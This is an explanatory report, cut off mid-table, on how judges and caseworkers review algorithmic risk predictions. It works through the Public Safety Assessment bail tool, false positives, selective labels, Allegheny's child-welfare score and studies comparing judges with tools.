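# Human review of machine predictions in legal decisions: catching errors and correcting the model

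## What does it mean for a person to review a machine's prediction in a legal case?

Courts and public agencies use statistical predictions to help decide who waits for trial in jail, who gets parole, which families a child-protection worker visits and which benefit claims an official checks. A prediction here is a model's estimate of an unknown fact about a person, such as the chance that a defendant will miss a court date. Most courts and agencies have a judge or caseworker review the prediction, usually alongside other material, and make the decision. Many laws require this review. Supporters expect reviewers to catch the model's mistakes in individual cases. They also expect repeated disagreement between reviewers and the model to show when the model needs changing.

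### A bail case from arrest to outcome

Shortly after an arrest, an American judge decides at a first hearing whether the defendant may go home until the case ends, and on what conditions. No court has found the defendant guilty yet, so the law treats detention as the exception. The judge mainly weighs the risks that the defendant will not return to court or will commit a new offence in the meantime.

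The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) estimates those risks. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed it from about 750,000 past cases. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah use it statewide, as do many counties and cities elsewhere, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment* by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), the organisation that trains courts to use the tool. APPR's *How the PSA Works* lists the nine factors it uses: the defendant's age, whether the current offence is violent, any pending charge, earlier misdemeanor convictions, earlier felony convictions, earlier violent convictions, missed hearings in the past two years, older missed hearings, and any earlier sentence to incarceration. The PSA produces separate scores from 1 to 6 for failure to appear and for a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for a new violent arrest.

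The points tables in APPR's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) let anyone score a case by hand. For example, a hypothetical 26-year-old man is arrested for shoplifting. He has another charge pending, has one earlier conviction for a misdemeanor (a minor offence), and missed one hearing last year. For failure to appear, the pending charge adds 1 point, the conviction 1 and the missed hearing 2, and the total of 4 converts to a score of 4. For a new arrest, the pending charge adds 3 points, the conviction 1 and the missed hearing 1, and the total of 5 also converts to a score of 4. On the violence scale he has 2 points, below the 4 needed for a flag.

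To turn predictions into a recommendation, meaning the action a tool suggests, local officials choose thresholds, which are scores above which the tool suggests something harsher. In a scheme for Arizona courts, the Laura and John Arnold Foundation (2015) added the two scores together. A sum of 2 to 5 meant release on only a promise to return, 6 to 8 meant release under increasingly strict conditions, and 9 to 12 meant maximum conditions if the judge released the defendant at all. The shoplifter's sum is 8, which brings the strictest of the three middle levels. If he were 22 instead of 26, he would have two more points toward the new-arrest score, and his sum would be 9, which brings maximum conditions. If the missed hearing turned out to be a clerk's error, both of his scores would drop to 3, and the sum of 6 would bring the lightest of the middle levels.

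Other places use different rules. In the City of New Orleans' *Decision-Making Matrix*, the two scores determine which of five risk levels applies, and a violence flag raises the level by one. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* now advises courts to leave detention out of the grid, because state and federal law determine whom a judge may detain.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes how judges reviewed predictions during a randomised trial of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin. Court staff scored every case, and if the case number was even, they gave the judge a printout of the scores, the recommendation and the supporting criminal history. The judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident in every case. Defence lawyers sometimes described the defendant's job, family and years in the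 area, and prosecutors sometimes added details about the arrest or the criminal record. The judge could accept, modify or ignore the recommendation. The judge mainly chose between a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return, and a cash bond, which the defendant must pay to get out.

A decision that departs from the tool's recommendation is an override. Suppose the judge hears that the shoplifter was in hospital on the day of the missed hearing, and releases him on his signature alone. Another judge might accept the risk estimate but make the same override because monthly check-ins seem too heavy a burden for a shoplifting charge, and the court file might not show which reason the judge had.

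Over the next months, the man either comes to court or doesn't, and the outcome goes into the record. Imai and colleagues had a year of such outcomes for 1,891 cases. The judge had ordered signature bonds in about three quarters of the cases, and just under 30% of the defendants missed court. Giving the judge the PSA made little overall difference to the decisions.

### Two kinds of error

Suppose a court uses a tool to score 1,000 defendants, 200 of whom would miss a hearing if released. The tool flags 300 defendants, meaning it recommends the harsher action for them, and 120 of those 300 would miss a hearing if released.

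| | Would miss court | Would appear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags | 120 correct flags | 180 false positives | 300 |
| Tool passes | 80 false negatives | 620 correct passes | 700 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

A false positive is a person the tool flags who would have done nothing wrong. A false negative is a person the tool passes who then does what it should have predicted. Precision is the share of flagged people who are flagged correctly, here 120 out of 300, or 40%. If a judge in this court followed every recommendation, three out of every five people who received the harsher treatment would have come back without it.

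Counting correct answers hides this. The tool is right about 740 people in 1,000, but a tool that never flagged anyone would be right about 800. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) similarly point out in *Man and Machine* that where fewer than 5% of arrestees reoffend, a model that predicts that nobody will reoffend is more than 95% accurate.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the threshold is raised so that the tool flags only the 100 highest scorers, perhaps 45 of them would miss court. Precision rises slightly to 45% and false positives fall from 180 to 55, but false negatives nearly double, from 80 to 155. If the threshold is instead lowered so that the tool flags 500 people rather than the original 300, 155 of the 500 would miss court. False negatives fall to 45, but false positives rise to 345, because 165 of the 200 additional people flagged would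 have appeared in court anyway.

Even at the strictest of these settings, most of the flagged people would have appeared in court. This is realistic, since APPR's *High-Fidelity Implementation of the Public Safety Assessment* notes that even people with the highest PSA scores are more likely to succeed on release than to fail.

Choosing the threshold is a value judgment, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi stress, and it should depend on what happens to the people flagged. Someone wrongly flagged loses little if the result is an extra phone call, but may lose a job if it is three weeks in jail. Imai and colleagues concluded from the Dane County data that the recommendations there might be needlessly severe unless a county gives enough weight to avoiding missed hearings and new crimes. A reviewer can therefore disagree with a recommendation without finding fault with the prediction behind it.

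### How accurate the tools are

Each threshold produces its own pair of error counts, so researchers usually compare tools by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen person who would miss court has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who would appear. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A systematic review by Desmarais and colleagues, cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, covered six pretrial tools, including the PSA, and found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. The invented court's three thresholds give an AUC of about 0.72, so its error counts are close to the best that the review found in deployed tools.

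AUC measures only ranking. If a tool doubled everyone's estimated risk, it would rank people the same way and have the same AUC, but its percentages would be badly wrong. Calibration is the match between predicted and actual rates. If a tool is well calibrated, about 20% of the people it scores at 20% will go on to do the predicted thing. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that very few validation studies report calibration, even though a judge who reads a score as a level of risk is relying on it.

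A tool that is well calibrated in one place may also be poorly calibrated in another. In the places where researchers developed and tested the PSA, people who scored 1 had a success rate of roughly 90%, but APPR warns that a court adopting the tool will not know its own rate until it has collected local data. APPR therefore advises validating the tool locally before launch where possible, or every one to three years afterwards.

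Most of these tools are simple. The PSA's weights appear to come from a standard regression, with the results rounded so that staff can add up whole numbers. The New York City Criminal Justice Agency's *Guide to Pretrial Release Assessment* (2026) describes another point scale, with eight factors that the agency drew from 1.6 million local cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one advanced machine-learning system in real use for crime risk assessment, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Some tools are less open than the PSA, notably COMPAS, a commercial tool whose owner publishes little about how it works. A judge with a PSA printout can usually see exactly why a defendant received a given score, but it is harder to know whether the score is wrong about that defendant.

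### The outcomes that nobody observes

We can fill in every cell of the error table only because the court is invented. In a real court, a defendant who stays in jail has no chance to skip a hearing, so nobody learns what he would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) attributes the problem to the fact that the data come from the same decision system that the new tool is meant to improve.

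The Dane County counts show how badly this can mislead. Among defendants with signature bonds, 439 of 1,410 missed court, or 31%. Among those with a large cash bond, of roughly $1,000 or more, only 32 of 219 did, or 15%. The judge treated this second group as the worst risks, and their lower rate is more likely because many of them could not pay and sat in jail than because they were the safest defendants. The money at stake might have brought some of them back, but defendants with small cash bonds missed court 33% of the time, and APPR reports that adequately designed studies do not show cash conditions improving attendance. A model trained on these records without correcting for detention would associate large bonds with reliable defendants.

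The missing outcomes also make false positives harder to detect than false negatives. A false negative becomes apparent when a released defendant fails to appear, and the judge may well read about it in the newspaper, but when a false positive keeps a defendant in jail, there is no evidence of the mistake. If the harsher action is supervised release, the outcome is visible but hard to interpret, because a defendant who attends every hearing might have done so without supervision.

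### Predictions outside the bail court

Judges use similar scores at sentencing, and parole boards use them when considering early release. Immigration officers in the United States have used a risk score when deciding whom to detain, and some American child-protection agencies score reports of neglect to help staff choose which ones to investigate. In welfare, the model typically predicts whether a claim involves fraud or error.

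IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a model that picks claims for review. Universal Credit is the country's main benefit for people of working age. The department says that the model will only help to select cases and that staff will make all the decisions. A month earlier, in a reply in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), a minister told a member of Parliament that the department does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. These statements are compatible, because checking whether a claim is accurate is a milder step than investigating fraud. Still, being selected is itself a burden that the person who later decides the case cannot undo, and critics of the test have raised concerns about stress on claimants.

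The department has longer experience with a model that scores requests for advances, the early payments that new claimants can ask for. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a member of staff reviews each request that the model marks as high risk and decides whether to pay. The model is about three times as effective as random selection at finding fraud risk. DWP told a parliamentary committee in a letter that, over three years, the model had led to around 7,000 rejected requests and less than £5 million in direct savings.

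### Which cases a person looks at

Review can cover every case or only some. In a bail court, a judge decides on each defendant whatever the score. With the advances model, staff see all the requests that the model flags, while many others go through automatically. Staff can then correct false positives, but they would never see a false negative if the department sent them only flagged requests.

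Review on request starts with a complaint, such as when a claimant who has lost a payment asks for a person to look at the file again. This takes far less work than checking every decision, and it directs attention to people who believe they have been wronged. But it depends on their knowing about the decision and having the time and confidence to contest it. It also finds only errors that hurt claimants, because nobody appeals a decision for being too lenient.

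An agency can also have people check a sample. APPR supplies courts with a worksheet for independent audits, in which an outsider rescores randomly selected PSA cases and compares the results with the original scores. These audits find misread criminal records, which automatic scoring does not prevent. The DWP mixes a random control group into the flagged requests it sends to staff, and does not tell them the risk rating or that a model produced the referral. Their decisions are therefore less likely to follow the model's, whereas the Dane County judge was given the scores. Checking a random sample does little for the thousands of people outside it, but it lets an agency estimate how often the model errs in each direction.

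### Correcting the case and correcting the model

The first purpose of review is to get the case at hand right. The judge who learns about the hospital stay can release the shoplifter that afternoon, even if the PSA never changes. The second is to show when the model or the threshold needs changing, which requires someone to record judges' decisions, including overrides, and compare them with what happened next. If judges in a county keep relaxing the conditions for defendants with a score of 4, and those defendants keep coming to court, the officials in charge of the grid have a reason to redraw it. APPR asks these officials to meet regularly and look at such results.

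The advances model is an example of this second job. The DWP compared how often the model flagged different groups in 2024–25 with how often staff then refused the flagged requests. Both rates were higher for claimants under 35 than for those aged 35 to 44, which the department took as a sign that the model was finding real fraud. The model also flagged some other age groups more often, but staff refused a smaller share of their flagged requests. It flagged claimants from abroad more often than UK nationals, but staff did not refuse their flagged requests at a higher rate. The department decided to retrain the model. The department's analysis counted a flag as correct whenever staff refused the payment, so it would have counted the wrongful refusal of an honest claimant as a success for the model.

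## Which errors can a human reviewer see that the model cannot?

To improve on a model's prediction, a reviewer has to know something that the model leaves out. A judge who uses the same facts as the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) but weighs them by instinct will probably do worse than the tool, which draws on far more cases than any judge could remember. A reviewer's advantage has four likely sources: one of the model's inputs may be wrong, the model may have no input for a fact that matters, the world may have changed since officials collected the data, or the law and the values behind it may have changed.

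### Wrong inputs and missing facts

Wrong inputs are the easiest errors to correct. If a defendant's record includes a conviction that belongs to another man with the same name, the defence lawyer can point this out, and staff can fix the entry and recalculate the score without anyone having to judge the defendant's risk.

Facts that the model never receives are harder to deal with. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) found both problems in 22,361 bail decisions by magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. The magistrates chose between a personal bond, which lets the defendant go home without paying, and a secured bond, which requires cash bail. The researchers modeled each of 21 magistrates with small decision trees, which are short chains of yes-or-no questions about facts such as age and past warrants. They kept every tree that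 reproduced the magistrate's choices about as well as the best one did. For about 18% of the decisions, none of the magistrate's trees matched the magistrate's choice.

They read the hearing forms for 100 of these puzzling decisions and traced all 100 to mistakes or gaps in the data. On one form, someone had ticked more than one type of bond, so the database showed a release even though the magistrate had argued against it in the comments. Sometimes the magistrate knew about events outside the county, as with a defendant who said he had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere. Other decisions depended on the details of the offence. Two men were charged with misdemeanor assault on a family member. The man who had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle got a personal bond with conditions, but the man who had punched his wife repeatedly and hit their three-month-old child did not.

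A judge who learns a fact like this cannot just correct an entry and rerun the score. The tool assigns no points for it, so the judge has to decide how far it changes the risk. Courts could give the model some of this information by recording more, and Manchanda and colleagues suggest that magistrates could note the severity of an assault consistently enough for a model to use it. But much of this information first comes out at the hearing, after the tool has produced its score.

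The Harris County findings show what magistrates respond to, but not whether the magistrates were right, because the trees predicted their choices rather than whether defendants came back to court. The forms also contain reasons for the ordinary decisions, so a researcher looking for a detail that explains a surprising decision will usually find something.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

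Better evidence on wrong inputs comes from a software fault. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studies the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of neglect or abuse the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave these workers the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses government records to estimate how likely each child is to be placed outside the home and how likely they are to be reported again. The worker sees one score from 1 to 20, the highest for any child on the call. If a child's placement score is 18 or more, the worker needs a supervisor's approval to decline to investigate.

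The county later discovered that its live database queries had been returning zeros for some inputs. A parent with a criminal record, for example, might have gone into the calculation as someone without one. The researchers recalculated the scores with the right inputs and compared them with those the workers had seen. Most of the displayed scores were correct or nearly so, but some were more than 12 points too low.

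The workers saw only the number, without an explanation or a list of inputs. But they had heard the call, and they could look up the family in the county's data system, where the history was still correct.

The workers investigated 66% of all the calls that the tool flagged as needing a supervisor's approval to turn down, and 57% of those it flagged by mistake, so they still followed most of the wrong flags. They did much better with scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, against around 30% of the others. The visits that followed support their judgment. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families in this range whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the rest.

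The workers showed no such skill with scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale. This may be because a long history behind a middling score gives a worker an obvious reason to investigate, while the file behind a score that is too high contains nothing as striking. Which errors people catch may also depend on the job. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations that contained human errors. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high, but for violent offences they were more likely to follow ones that were mistakenly low.

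The hotline study is encouraging for human review, but its evidence covers only errors caused by wrong inputs. The "correct" score in the study is the model's own estimate with the right inputs, so workers who sided with it were recovering information that the tool was supposed to have had. The study doesn't establish whether they could also catch the errors that the model makes when its inputs are right.

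The workers may not have noticed that a score was wrong, either. Someone who ignored the score and judged from the call and the records would produce much the same pattern. The workers didn't ignore the scores altogether, because the share of high-scoring calls they investigated rose from 58% to 71% after the tool was introduced. But the study looks back at real decisions, and nobody assigned wrong scores at random, which would have been unethical, so it can't distinguish workers who spotted a wrong score from workers who gave scores little weight.

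The study also cannot show which part of the set-up mattered. De-Arteaga and colleagues think access to the underlying records was important, and they point out that the workers had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. New hotline workers have never screened calls without a score, and may be less practised at reading those records.

### Changes in the world and in the law

The hotline workers could find the correct inputs in a database, but when the world changes, a prediction can be wrong even if every input is correct. Fagan (2022), in *The Un-Modeled World*, takes two conditions for machine learning from the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. The machine must be able to detect a pattern, and the pattern must repeat in a similar enough setting. Fagan illustrates this with the board game Go. If the champion Ke Jie could change the rules so that players captured pieces only at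 the edges of the board, he would easily beat the program AlphaGo until it had retrained.

Courts change their procedures fairly often. Suppose a county starts to let defendants attend hearings by video. Its bail tool learned from years when everyone had to travel to court, so it will overestimate the risk of nonappearance for people who used to miss hearings because they had no way to get there. The judge who runs the video hearings knows about the change on the first day, but it will take months to appear in the attendance records.

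A change in the law can make old data misleading too. Harris County used to set bail for misdemeanors by a fixed schedule, and people who couldn't pay stayed in jail. A court settlement in 2019 gave magistrates more discretion and aimed to end detention for lack of money. The county's public records go back to 2009, but Manchanda and colleagues used only cases from 2020 onwards, when the new rules were in steady use. A model trained on the earlier cases would reflect how released defendants behaved when release depended on money, and its predictions might be badly wrong for the people magistrates release now.

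A model can still predict past decisions accurately after people's view of the right outcome has changed. *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In* (Crootof, 2019) gives the example of American statutes that set very different sentences for two forms of cocaine, crack and powder. Many people came to see the difference as unjust, and Congress narrowed it in 2010. A tool built to recommend typical sentences from the older cases would recommend the same severe sentences today. Even if it predicted perfectly what a judge in 2005 would have done, a judge today would have good reason to override it.

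### When people should overrule the machine

Lawyers have long argued about whether to write the law as rules or as standards. A rule settles the answer in advance, for example by requiring a cash bond from anyone who has missed two hearings. A standard, such as "release the defendant unless there is a serious risk of flight", leaves more to the judgment of the person who applies it. Machine learning seems to strengthen the case for rules, because a computer can draw very detailed ones from many past cases.

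Fagan and Levmore (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Rules, Standards, and Judicial Discretion*, think that rules will prevail where measurement is straightforward and prediction is accurate, and that people should leave those rules alone. But they argue that machine-made rules are unreliable where the future differs from the past or where any of three statistical problems is likely. In those areas they want the law to rely on looser standards, and they expect lawmakers to overrule the machine much as judges today overrule outdated precedents.

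One of the three problems is overfitting, which happens when a model learns coincidences in its data. Suppose a small county has records of 60 past defendants, with 40 facts about each. With so many facts and so few people, some irrelevant fact, such as being arrested on a Tuesday, will probably line up with missed hearings by chance. A model that uses the day of arrest will do well on those 60 people and badly on the next 60. A reviewer who sees the rule can reject it at once, because the day of arrest has no plausible effect on whether someone misses a hearing.

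A reviewer can also notice an omitted variable, a fact that affects the outcome but is missing from the data, such as the severity of an assault in Harris County. The model cannot use the missing fact, and it may also assign that fact's effect to another fact in the data, which distorts the rule for everyone.

Omitting a variable can even reverse the apparent relationship between two others. Statisticians call this a reversal paradox, and the best-known version is Simpson's paradox. For example, a county might have two courthouses, one near where most people live and one far away, and a bail tool whose data include each defendant's employment but not their courthouse.

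| | Employed defendants who missed court | Unemployed defendants who missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Distant courthouse | 120 of 400 (30%) | 35 of 100 (35%) |
| Near courthouse | 10 of 100 (10%) | 60 of 400 (15%) |
| Both together | 130 of 500 (26%) | 95 of 500 (19%) |

At each courthouse, the share of employed defendants who miss hearings is five percentage points lower than the share of unemployed defendants who do, but in the pooled data it is seven points higher. The pooled figure is misleading because four fifths of the employed defendants had their cases at the distant courthouse, where both groups miss more hearings.

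Now suppose the tool recommends supervision for anyone with a predicted risk above 20%. It will flag all the employed defendants and none of the unemployed, so it will flag the safest of the four groups (employed defendants at the near courthouse, at 10%) and miss the riskiest (unemployed defendants at the distant courthouse, at 35%). If the tool had the courthouse as an input, the same threshold would flag everyone at the distant courthouse and nobody at the near one, reducing false positives from 370 to 345 and false negatives from 95 to 70.

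The usual checks would not reveal the problem. The tool is well calibrated across the county, since 26% of the people it scores at 26% miss court. More data of the same kind would only confirm the pooled figures. The seven-point gap would pass a standard significance test, while the five-point gap at either courthouse is small enough to be chance.

To see and undo the reversal, a reviewer has to know both that one courthouse is hard to reach and that employed defendants mostly have their cases there. A reviewer who knew only about the distance would lower every estimate at the near courthouse but still consider employed defendants the worse risk.

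Fagan and Levmore add that huge data sets are rare in law, so we should not expect AI to outperform people there. This part of the argument looks weak for bail. The developers of the PSA and of New York City's tool had plenty of past cases, and both tools use only a few factors, which leaves little room for overfitting. The argument is stronger for rare outcomes and small jurisdictions, though omitted variables and changed conditions are a problem with data sets of any size.

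The reviewer has even less data than the model. A judge may give far too much weight to the memory of one defendant who fled after making a promise much like the one now before the court, which is also overfitting, to a sample of one. A shortage of data therefore does not by itself favour the reviewer, whose advantage is an understanding of causes. The judge knows why distance would keep people from court and why Tuesday would not. Where nobody has a good idea of what drives the outcome, a reviewer may do no better than the model.

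### Can automation freeze the law?

In a common-law system, where courts build on earlier decisions, the law often changes through small departures that later judges follow and extend. It also changes as judges learn new things and as younger people with different views replace those who retire. Crootof points out that an AI program does not keep up with these changes unless somebody retrains it.

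Crootof calls the danger technological-legal lock-in. Once a court or an agency has turned a rule into software, inertia and lobbying may make the software as hard to change as a statute, and it is harder to notice. The programmers may also settle questions that the legislature left open. Crootof describes an experiment in which groups of coders automated the enforcement of New York speed limits. For a given driving scenario, programs by coders told to follow the letter of the law issued an average of 498 tickets, compared with 1.5 for those told to follow its intent. The results also varied enormously within the first group. A police officer can choose between letter and intent at each stop, but a program keeps applying its programmers' choice.

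Crootof gives reasons to doubt that a human reviewer would keep the law up to date. Overrides are meant for unusual cases, but when values shift, the tool's ordinary results become outdated, and a judge would have to override it in case after case. Judges may also get used to the tool's limits and stop thinking of them as choices that someone made.

Re and Solow-Niederman (2019), in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, think the standards people use to judge courts will also shift. They contrast equitable justice, which relies on discretionary moral judgment, with codified justice, which favours standardization. AI adjudication is efficient and at least looks impartial, so it benefits from a preference for codified justice and then strengthens that preference. They expect the greatest effects in areas where people have especially valued discretion, such as criminal justice and appeals.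 If they are right, fewer judges will feel entitled to override the model by the time an override is needed.

These three authors wrote in 2019, when Crootof considered AI particularly ill-suited to applying legal rules and balancing values. AI has since become much better at legal reasoning. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 an experiment that other researchers had run on 61 American federal judges. The task was to decide which state's law applied to a hypothetical car accident. The experimenters varied whether the legal test was a rule or a standard, which party seemed more sympathetic, and where the accident took place. GPT-5, unlike the judges, reached the legally correct outcome every time.

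The objection that AI can't apply a standard no longer holds in general, at least where the law has a definite answer. But a system this reliable may even increase the risk that the law stops developing. A judge who bends the law for a sympathetic party is usually making a mistake, and the experiment rightly treats it as one. A few such departures are the start of better law, though, and a decision maker that always follows settled law will never make them.

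The law can also go unchanged for years without any software. Human judges applied the cocaine statutes for decades because they were bound by them, and the statutes were already about twenty years old when the report that Crootof cites on the subject came out in 2006. A county's release grid is easier to change than an act of Congress, since local officials can redraw it at a meeting. Crootof also accepts that a society may want to lock some rules in, as it does with a constitution. But she doubts that tools will be kept up to date without enforced requirements for frequent updates and a dedicated budget.

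### What reviewers do with the extra facts

The discussion so far assumes that a reviewer will use an extra fact sensibly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi divide the information a judge takes in into recorded facts that the model also has, relevant facts that it lacks, and noise. They list a defendant's expressions of remorse among the facts that a model might miss, and demeanour among the cues that mean little. But a judge takes in both together, with nothing to mark which is which, and may find it hard to tell them apart in the few minutes available for each case.

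There is some evidence that noise in judges' decisions can outweigh the benefit of the extra facts they see. In a study of bail in New York City that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss, a model that imitated the judges' decisions did better at reducing crime than the judges did. Such a model keeps the judges' usual way of weighing the recorded facts and drops everything else they responded to. If the extra facts had helped on balance, dropping them should have made the results worse. Some judges seem to pick out the useful facts much better than others.

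When Manchanda and colleagues matched similar cases in Harris County, the same magistrate reached the same result 76% of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time, which is close to chance. The 76% probably overstates the magistrates' consistency, because the researchers had already removed the decisions that broke each magistrate's usual pattern. Unrecorded details could account for some of the disagreement between magistrates, but many of the disagreements followed facts that were in the data, such as the defendant's age, which the magistrates knew and any model would also have. For defendants aged 24 or younger, the decision trees for two of the magistrates gave opposite answers in 94% of cases.

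## Do reviewers correct more errors than they add?

When a judge overrides a recommendation, the change can remove an error or add one. Researchers measure which happens more often by comparing the judge's decisions with what would have happened if the court had followed the tool. They can also compare the judge's decisions with and without the tool. The two comparisons can give different results, because a judge might improve on a poor tool and still gain nothing from seeing its recommendations. Two studies of American bail courts reach opposite conclusions about whether judges or tools are more accurate, and a study of sentencing in Virginia complicates the question.

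### Separating accuracy from leniency

Suppose a tool recommends releasing 85 of every 100 defendants and a judge releases only 75. The people the judge releases will probably miss fewer hearings and commit fewer offences, but that doesn't make the judge a better predictor. The court could have achieved the same reduction by lowering the tool's threshold to detain ten more people.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compares each judge with the tool at the same release rate. If a judge releases 75% of defendants, the paper estimates how much misconduct there would have been if the court had instead released the 75% with the lowest risk scores. Misconduct means missing a hearing or being arrested again before the case ends. A judge who is stricter than the tool but agrees with it about who is riskiest will release exactly those people, so the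 two misconduct rates will be equal. The rates will differ only if the judge ranks defendants differently. For example, if 12 of the judge's 75 released defendants commit misconduct and only 9 of the 75 lowest scorers would have, the rates are 16% for the judge and 12% for the tool. The judge's overrides have then added four percentage points of misconduct without reducing the number of people jailed.

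This comparison is fair only if the judge's aim is the one the tool was built for. In the city studied, the law lets bail judges consider only the risk of misconduct, so a judge cannot explain a poor record by pointing to other goals, such as punishment.

The selective labels problem still applies, because the tool would have released some people whom the judge detained. To address this, the researchers used the court's rota, under which about 60 judges covered the court day and night. Among people arrested at the same time and place, the assignment of judges was close to random. The judges therefore saw similar mixes of defendants, but some released far more of them than others.

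If a judge released every defendant the tool recommended releasing, the misconduct rate among those defendants would be the tool's own misconduct rate. Some judges came close to doing this. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate for this group against the misconduct rate of those released, fitted a straight line and extended it to a release rate of 100%. At that point the line gave a misconduct rate of 13.8%, which is their estimate for the tool at its own threshold. They repeated this at other thresholds to estimate the tool's misconduct rate at the release rate of each judge in the city.

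The estimate depends heavily on using the way cases were assigned to judges. If the researchers had ignored it and only allowed for the best and worst that detained defendants might have done if released, the share of judges who did worse than the tool could have been anything from 0% to 98%.

### Bail judges in a mid-Atlantic city

The data cover 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's own tool scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and, separately, on the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention for anyone who scored 6 on the risk of a new arrest. The judge received a report with the scores, the recommendation and the facts they were based on, along with details that the tool did not use, such as the defendant's address and a description of the charges. Judges generally decided from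 this report before the hearing, which took place by video and usually lasted less than five minutes.

| | Released before trial | Detained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool recommended release | 28,208 | 3,784 | 31,992 |
| Tool recommended detention | 3,142 | 2,721 | 5,863 |

The judges overrode 12% of the release recommendations and 54% of the detention recommendations. Harsh overrides still outnumbered lenient ones because release was recommended far more often. The detained group includes people who stayed in jail because they did not pay cash bail, so some harsh overrides reflect the defendant's finances as well as the judge's view of the risk.

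The researchers estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the tool would have at the same release rate, and 10% did better. Angelova and colleagues report the same split in the 2025 *Review of Economic Studies* version. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The researchers estimate that the city could have avoided about 300 incidents of misconduct a year by following the scores, without detaining more people.

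They also claim that most judges' overrides were no better than random. Among the defendants the judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct. The estimated rate would have been 14.7% if the city had released everybody, and about the same if judges had chosen whom to release at random. They estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than random selection.

This claim is much less secure than the comparison with the tool. The two rates imply that only about 9% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct. If they had behaved like released defendants with the same recommendation, about 20% would have. The 9% could be right if judges were reacting to misleading details, or if cash bail mostly held people who were poor rather than risky. But the margin of error around the 14.7% is just wide enough to allow 20%. The estimated share of judges who do worse than random also falls to 20%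 when the researchers count only missed hearings.

The finding that most judges do worse than the tool holds up better. The share who did worse was 76% when the researchers counted only missed hearings and 94% when they counted only violent arrests. It never fell below 74% when they divided defendants by race, age, education or the seriousness of the charge. It was 91% when they gave each type of misconduct a cost in money, with a violent crime counting for far more than a missed hearing. The judges therefore do not seem to have been accepting more minor misconduct in order to prevent serious crimes.

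The judges also tended to widen racial gaps in release. The researchers estimated how much more often each judge released white defendants than non-white defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct. About two thirds of the judges had a larger gap than the tool would have had at the same release rate. The more accurate judges generally had smaller gaps too, so a willingness to give up accuracy for racial fairness can't explain these results.

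### What set the better judges apart

Each judge has only a few hundred cases, so some judges will look good by luck. To check for this, the researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. Judges' performance in the two halves had a correlation of 0.64 after correcting for statistical noise, so the differences between judges were largely real.

They then divided the judges into a weaker group, who each had at least a 90% chance of being worse than the tool, and a stronger group of everyone else. This definition of "stronger" is generous because it includes judges who were probably worse than the tool. Even so, the stronger group's misconduct rate was 1.5 points lower than the tool's on average, while the weaker group's was 3.5 points higher.

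The stronger and weaker judges overrode the tool about equally often and at similar scores, so the stronger judges did not do better by deferring to it more. Both groups also responded in much the same way to the facts the tool used, such as past arrests. Experience, gender and political party made no clear difference to which group a judge was in. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group, but with only 62 judges, that could easily be due to chance.

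The groups differed in how they used private information, meaning facts the judge can see and the tool cannot. The researchers showed this by training a model to imitate each group's decisions using only the facts available to the tool. The two imitations performed almost identically, and slightly worse than the tool. But the stronger judges did better than their imitation, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. The weaker judges' use of the recorded facts accounted for only about 0.7 of their 3.5 extra points of misconduct. Most of the rest presumably came from other things they responded to.

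Some of the information behind the judges' decisions was on the report. Among defendants with the same score and recorded history, the weaker judges were about 9 percentage points less likely to release those with an out-of-state address, compared with about 3 points for the stronger judges. An out-of-state address was a weak predictor of misconduct. The stronger judges were more wary of people accused of violence against an adult, which did predict misconduct. The weaker judges also became stricter for a few shifts after hearing that an unrelated defendant had been arrested for a violent crime while on release. When 28 of the judges answered a survey about how they set cash bail, the stronger ones put more weight on mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford, while the weaker ones put more weight on race.

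The stronger judges were also about 10 percentage points less likely to set cash bail, and more likely to require supervision or treatment for drugs and alcohol. If treatment prevents misconduct, part of their advantage came from helping defendants after release rather than from predicting who was safe to release. The study can't separate the two because it treats each decision as a choice between release and detention. Defendants did better in front of these judges either way, but a court could copy a good treatment policy much more easily than it could copy a judge's skill at predicting risk.

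### The randomised trial in Dane County

In the Dane County trial, the judge had the PSA printout in about half of the cases. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed the trial's 1,891 cases in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, classifying each recommendation and decision as either a signature bond or cash bail.

| | Judge without the PSA | Judge with the PSA |
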